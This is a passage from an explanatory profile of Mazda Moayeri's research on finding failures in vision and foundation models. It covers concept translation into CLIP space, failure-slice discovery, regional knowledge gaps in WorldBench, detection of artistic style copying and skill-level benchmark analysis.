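Here f(x) is the first model's embedding of picture x, and c(x) is CLIP's. The expression measures how far the translated embedding is from CLIP's. The team chose a linear layer because a more flexible translation could change the meaning of the embedding. In their tests, about a fifth of the training pictures was enough to train the layer.

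To find pictures of "red food", a user inserts the phrase into several templates, such as "a photo of the large red food", and CLIP's text encoder turns each into an embedding. The average of these embeddings is the concept vector. The user then compares it with the translated embedding of every picture by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. "American lobster" was among the highest-ranked classes for this phrase. Within that class, uncooked lobsters, which aren't red, ranked lowest. Searching for another phrase requires a new text embedding but no further training.

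Class names work in the same way, so the translation also lets ordinary vision models do zero-shot classification. On a task with 17 broad categories, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. These models were trained on about 0.3% as many pictures as CLIP, and the versions tested were about a third of its size.

The clearest failure was on digits, where most models barely beat guessing, probably because telling a 3 from an 8 helps little in recognising ImageNet's objects. The colour results are harder to interpret. Most models outperformed CLIP at naming colours, but the test used only eleven plain patches, one for each colour. When the team used concept vectors to detect attributes in RIVAL10's photographs, colours were among the attributes detected least reliably.

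The team also used the vectors to build a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores a picture for named concepts and then chooses a class from those scores alone. It reached 93.8% accuracy on RIVAL10's ten classes without using the attribute labels, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier given the correct attributes. The concept scores also make some errors easy to explain. When the classifier mistook a truck for a ship, the concept that contributed most to "ship" was "blue", probably because of the sky. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) later brought concept bottleneck models into the same framework as dictionary learning.

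In the reverse direction, the team translated vectors into CLIP's space and used the language model GPT-2 to turn them into words. They generated one word for each of the vectors that three classifiers use to represent ImageNet's classes. People judged the word relevant to pictures of the class 92% to 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since a broad word such as "dog" could be relevant to many classes.

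Moayeri and colleagues take the results as evidence that vision models learn many concepts beyond their training labels, and that different models represent pictures in similar ways. The translation shows that an embedding contains information about a concept, but not that the model uses this information when it classifies. Testing that requires changing the model. The Reliable AI Lab at UMD later mapped individual parts of vision transformers into CLIP's space and removed the ten parts most associated with location but not with birds. The DeiT transformer's accuracy on the group of pictures it had classified least accurately rose from 73.3% to 81.5%.

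### Starting the search with words

A model's failures are harder to describe than a single concept, because a failure may depend on several things at once. Earlier methods grouped misclassified pictures by their embeddings, then described each group in words. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023), with Moayeri as third author, found that pictures with similar embeddings may share few visible attributes, so the descriptions may not fit. PRIME instead uses an existing tagging model to list what each picture contains, then searches for combinations of tags associated with low accuracy.

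On a set of animal pictures, a classifier recognised 86.23% of apes overall, but only 41.88% in pictures with all three of the tags "black", "hang" and "branch". Each tag alone lowered accuracy, but the combination lowered it most. To avoid unnecessary tags in its descriptions, PRIME keeps a tag only if dropping it raises accuracy by a set amount, such as 5 points for a group of three. With up to four tags per group and at least 30 pictures in each group, it found 132 failures across 17 classes in under five minutes.

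A class with 100 tags has nearly four million possible groups of four, so the classifier will have low accuracy on some of them by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions on pictures that PRIME had not used in its search, and the classifier did poorly on those too. PRIME can still find only failures that the tagging model's tags can describe.

Moayeri is also third of five authors on *SpurLens*, the study of language models that accept images. The crowd method had found no spurious feature for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes, and it needed people to judge each feature. SpurLens instead uses GPT-4 to suggest possible spurious cues and an object detector to rank images by how clearly each cue appears. People agreed with the detector about 90% of the time on ImageNet. As in the spuriosity rankings, the team then compares accuracy on the highest- and lowest-ranked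 images.

The cues also led models to detect objects that weren't there. On ImageNet pictures without the object, GPT-4o mini's false positive rate was 0.2% without the strongest cue and 5.2% with it. The team later added a test of Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026. Its accuracy at recognising objects that were present still fell by an average of 13.8 points when the strongest cue was missing.

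Warning a model about the cues did little to help. On Hard ImageNet pictures that lacked the strongest cue, Llama 3.2 recognised 84.7% of objects with an ordinary prompt and 85.6% when the prompt named that cue. Listing more possible cues in the prompt reduced this to 63.2%. The team also trained simple classifiers on embeddings from such a model's image encoder, leaving out the language model. An average gap of about 6 points remained, so at least some of the bias arises before the language model receives the picture.

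## Why did he turn to testing foundation models, and what does he say about trust in AI?

In his early work, Moayeri searched mainly for one kind of failure, a classifier's reliance on spurious features. Foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve many purposes, can fail in far more ways. In his dissertation, Moayeri argues that nobody can check for all of these failures by hand, and that researchers should search for them with the help of auxiliary models, which help examine or describe the model under study. Text-to-Concept and PRIME both use auxiliary models.

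In 2024 he led four papers on foundation models, covering unusual-looking objects, facts about countries, artists' styles, and the skills that test questions require. Newer models have since superseded the ones he and his coauthors tested.

### Objects that look unusual for their class

In standard zero-shot classification, CLIP represents each class by one vector, the average embedding of 80 short phrases containing the class name. In *Embracing Diversity* (2024), work from Moayeri's internship at Meta, he, Rabbat and colleagues showed that a single vector represents unusual members of a class poorly. CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears but only 45.2% of peeled ones and 30.3% of puréed ones. It recognised 84.5% of typical foxes but 52.0% of Arctic foxes, which can look more like typical wolves.

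CLIP often did better when the text described the unusual form. For example, adding "molten" to "cake" raised average precision, a measure of how well CLIP matches the text to the right pictures, by more than 40 points. The team therefore gave each class many vectors. They asked Vicuna, a 2023 language model, to list the kinds and states of each object, what often appears near it, and the regions and income levels a photograph might come from. CLIP's text encoder turned each description into a vector.

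Averaging all these vectors would do little for the Arctic fox, because most descriptions of foxes fit a typical one better. The team instead scored each class by its closest descriptions:

score = average of the k highest similarities between the picture and the vectors of the class

Suppose a picture of an Arctic fox has similarities of 0.34, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.18 to four descriptions of foxes, and 0.29, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26 to four of wolves. Averaging all four gives 0.26 for "fox" and 0.275 for "wolf", so the picture is misclassified as a wolf. Averaging only the two highest (k = 2) gives 0.33 and 0.285, so it is correctly classified as a fox. The team used k = 16 with far more descriptions.

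One of their tests used DollarStreet, a set of photographs from homes in different countries and income groups. They compared their method with the standard one and with WaffleCLIP, which adds random words or characters to the class name.

| Accuracy on DollarStreet (%) | Overall | Worst region | Worst income group | Worst fifth of subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per class | 51.51 | 42.43 | 34.76 | 11.01 |
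| WaffleCLIP | 51.37 | 42.71 | 34.97 | 10.74 |
| 16 closest descriptions | 52.70 | 44.04 | 37.21 | 15.05 |

The gains were largest where accuracy had been lowest. On GeoDE, another geographically varied dataset, the new method raised accuracy from 90.15% to 91.75%, but WaffleCLIP reached 91.59% with random text, so well-chosen descriptions added little there. The team then kept the method unchanged and tested it on nine more datasets. Average accuracy rose from 60.74% to 62.55% overall, and from 28.96% to 30.46% on the worst fifth of classes.

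Lowering k can further improve accuracy on the worst classes, but overall accuracy eventually falls because a single misleading description from another class can determine the answer. Users can therefore choose how much overall accuracy to give up for better results on those classes.

The closest descriptions also explain each prediction, since they alone determine the score. For one white fox, these descriptions included "arctic fox" and "white fox". The lists can reveal likely mistakes in advance. Vicuna listed the gibbon, an ape, under both "ape" and "monkey", and the standard method recognised only 14% of gibbons, compared with 93.5% of other apes.

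### Facts about countries

In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) tested whether language models know more about some countries than others. They chose 11 World Bank statistics, including population, unemployment and access to electricity, each covering about 200 countries. They put 2,225 questions to each of 20 language models released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. A program extracted a number from 88.9% of the answers.

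For an answer a and a true value b, they measured the error as:

absolute relative error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

The error is 0 for an exact answer and can't exceed 1. If a country has 10 million people and a model answers 8 million, the error is 0.2. An answer ten times too large or too small has an error of 0.9.

The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. It rose steadily as income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions, and nearly all the gaps were far larger than those from grouping countries at random.

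Relative error can make small mistakes look large when the true value is close to zero, as with carbon emissions per person in very poor countries. Emissions had some of the widest gaps, but most of the other statistics had gaps too, so this effect can't be the whole explanation.

It remains unclear why the models made larger errors for some countries. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the training data contained less about those countries, although the World Bank publishes figures for nearly all of them. Neither population nor GDP correlated well with error. The training data for some models probably named the World Bank as a source, but the models did not learn its figures. The average error was 0.465 across 650 answers that mentioned the bank, so citing it did not indicate that an answer was accurate.

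In the one case the team tested, letting a model from the company Cohere search the internet cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02.

Later tests also found that models know more about some regions than others. *TiEBe* (2025) used more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, and models did better on countries with higher GDP, higher human development and more years of schooling. In *ListQA* (2026), models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian material. However, 78% of its questions came from North American material, so the results for other continents rest on far fewer questions. South America was among the regions with the best results, so wealth alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

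### Artists' styles

Researchers had already looked for generated pictures that duplicate images from a model's training data. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) argued that this approach misses the copying of style. They gave Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, the titles of 1,500 works by Van Gogh. Most of the images it produced were far from duplicates, but elements of his style appeared consistently.

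The team defined a style as a set of elements that often occur together across an artist's work. This let them detect copying by classifying a set of pictures by artist. Their tool, ArtSavant, compares the set with about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists from the online collection WikiArt.

DeepMatch, one part of the tool, is a small network that predicts the artist of each picture from its CLIP embedding. It reports a match only if it predicts the same artist for at least half the pictures in a set. On real paintings held out of training, it identified the artist of 72.8% of single pictures and recognised 89.3% of the artists from sets of their work.

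The other part, TagMatch, was less accurate and ranked the correct artist first 61.6% of the time, but an artist or a judge can inspect the reasons for its matches. It uses CLIP to tag pictures with terms from a list of 260, then looks for combinations that few artists share. For Salomon van Ruysdael, a Dutch painter, it found "boats", "Dutch influences" and "smooth texture/application", a combination unique to him in the collection. The tags are imperfect. When three people judged a tag on each of 1,000 images, at least two rejected it in 17% of cases, and all three gave the same answer in only 51%.

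The team then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney with painting titles and the artists' names. On average across the three generators, DeepMatch recognised the intended style for 20.2% of the 372 artists. It attributed at least 75% of the generated pictures to the intended artist for 16 artists, including Van Gogh and Monet but also living artists such as Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

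The 20.2% applies to simple prompts and to artists with at least 100 works on WikiArt. DeepMatch learned from real paintings, so it may also miss a copied style if generated pictures differ from paintings in other ways. It may also flag copying where there is none, since real artists often resemble one another. Moayeri tested this in his dissertation by running DeepMatch on the work of each artist's closest real counterpart, and it flagged copying for only three artists. Copyright law does not protect style as such, so a match does not by itself establish infringement.

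### Sorting test questions by skill

During his Microsoft internship, Moayeri returned to the problem of averages that hide weaknesses. Across 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, the overall accuracies of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by at most 0.4%. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) looked for differences that these averages might hide. They needed to know which skills each question required, but few benchmarks label these skills, and labeling them by hand is expensive when the questions are hard.

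They asked GPT-4o to write out a solution to each question, using one skill per step and naming that skill at several levels of detail. A step in a music question might have the labels "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". A program extracted the labels, merged those with nearly the same meaning, and grouped the questions by skill into what the team calls "skill-slices". Broader labels produce larger groups, whose averages are more reliable but less specific.

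The 46,000 questions yielded 332 groups with at least 100 questions each. Most of the benchmarks combine pictures with text, and one has text only. Pooling the benchmarks helped because a skill that is rare in one may be common across several. Researchers use GPT-4o only to label the questions, and can then use the labels to compare any models, even without access to their internal workings.

To check GPT-4o's skill labels, the team mixed its labels for a question with an equal number of unrelated skills and asked three models which were relevant. The unrelated skills would show whether a checker was accepting everything. The models accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels. In a smaller check of 640 skills, people accepted 95.7% of the labels and agreed with the models 92.8% of the time.

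GPT-4o's skill labels were about as relevant for questions it answered wrongly as for those it answered correctly. In one example, it misread two notes in sheet music but correctly listed note identification as a required skill. This matters because the most useful test questions are ones that some models get wrong.

The models differed widely on some skills. Compared with the average of the other two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. GPT-4o had a 16.7% advantage at identifying traffic signals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, by about 50% on many legal skills. The team couldn't explain these differences because the companies don't disclose enough about their training. Chance also makes the largest gaps among hundreds of skills look somewhat larger than they are.

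To test whether the differences carry over to new questions, the team sent each question to the model with the best record on its skills. They left that question out when calculating the records. Each model's score was a weighted average:

score = Σ(a / n) / Σ(1 / n)

Here a is the model's accuracy on one of the question's skills, n is the number of questions in that skill's group, and the sums cover all the skills the question requires. Smaller groups get more weight because they tend to represent more specific skills. If a question needs one skill with 100 questions and another with 1,000, the first skill gets ten times the weight. A model with accuracies of 80% and 60% on them scores 78.2%, and one with 70% and 75% scores 70.5%, so the first model gets the question.

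This raised accuracy by up to 3.2% compared with using any one of the three models alone. On MMLU Pro, the text-only benchmark, the gain was 3.5% to 6.8%. A drawback of this routing in practice is that GPT-4o must first write out a solution to identify the skills.

Most questions require several skills, so a model may do badly on questions grouped under one skill because of another skill they share. The team therefore turned single steps into short questions, such as "What are the notes?", and asked each one five times. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Across 60 skills, models gave contradictory answers more often on skills where their accuracy was low, with a correlation of −0.675. The test can miss a weakness if a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

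### His case for transparency

Moayeri begins his dissertation with the public's unease about AI. He cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. He sees the unreliability of AI as one cause of this unease.

Moayeri argues that the traditional way to make a technology safe, thinking of the most likely failures and testing for each, doesn't work well for AI because it has too many uses for anyone to list the failures in advance. Testing for even a known failure usually requires costly new data, such as pictures of cows without grass. Models also fail in ways that people don't expect, so a fault may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

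Moayeri wants a "concise and global understanding" of when a system fails and when people can depend on it. He thinks average accuracy isn't enough, because users can't learn from it whether a model will work in their own case or what kinds of input it handles poorly. The range of possible failures is too vast for people to search by hand, so he proposes using auxiliary models.

Moayeri's idea of transparency broadened between his 2023 preliminary exam and his dissertation. In the exam abstract, he mainly discussed tools that reveal a model's inner workings. The dissertation also covers clearer information about what a model can and can't do, which researchers can get from its answers alone. He doesn't think everyone who uses AI has to understand it perfectly, but he treats transparency as a requirement in copyright cases, because judges and juries can't use a finding that nobody can explain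 to them.

He also connects reliability with fairness, since the cases developers overlook may affect some groups more than others. He expects the work to continue as models change and people find new uses for them. The four papers show that such methods can find failures, but they don't test whether people who see the results make better decisions about when to trust AI.

Moayeri's public views on AI appear in his papers, his dissertation and the exam abstract. In the skills paper, he and his colleagues write that help from strong models may become more important as fewer people are qualified to label test questions themselves. They relate this to scalable oversight, the area of AI safety that studies how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge.

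### When the auxiliary model is wrong

Auxiliary models also make mistakes, and an error in a description or label can mislead anyone who relies on it. Moayeri and his colleagues address this partly by checking samples of the models' output. For *Embracing Diversity*, they read 300 of the language model's outputs and found none inaccurate, although 2.7% were uninformative, such as "size" as a description of a dog. They acknowledge that the model still made errors, such as listing the gibbon as a monkey. Their scoring method limits the effect of such errors, because a description that matches nothing in the picture is unlikely to be among the 16 closest descriptions.

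The labels in the skills paper are harder to verify. The models that checked them may share some of GPT-4o's blind spots, so the human check is especially important, but it covered only 640 of about 690,000 labels. Both checks tested whether the listed skills were relevant, not whether any were missing. Moayeri and colleagues accept that the lists may be incomplete and that labels could become less accurate on harder benchmarks. They recommend repeating the check on every new set of questions.

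Sorting a benchmark's questions by skill doesn't fix flaws in the benchmark itself, even if the skill labels are correct. Kearns (2025), in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers too often treat benchmark scores as if they were capabilities. A model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may contain errors, and small changes in wording can shift the results.

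Kearns also shows that some statistical methods for inferring capabilities from benchmark scores largely measure model size. Moayeri's comparison is less open to this criticism because his three main models had almost the same overall accuracy. A difference in general strength can't easily explain why one of them led in chemistry and trailed in law.

The skills paper gives two kinds of evidence that its results carry over to other questions. First, a model's accuracy on each skill in MMLU Pro correlates at 0.79 or higher with its accuracy on the same skill in the benchmarks with pictures. But this could be because some skills are hard for every model. The second kind, the gain from routing, is stronger evidence because it depends on differences between the models. But the team left out only one question at a time, so the records still included other questions from the same benchmark. Some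 of the gain may come from a model's advantage on a whole benchmark rather than on a particular skill.
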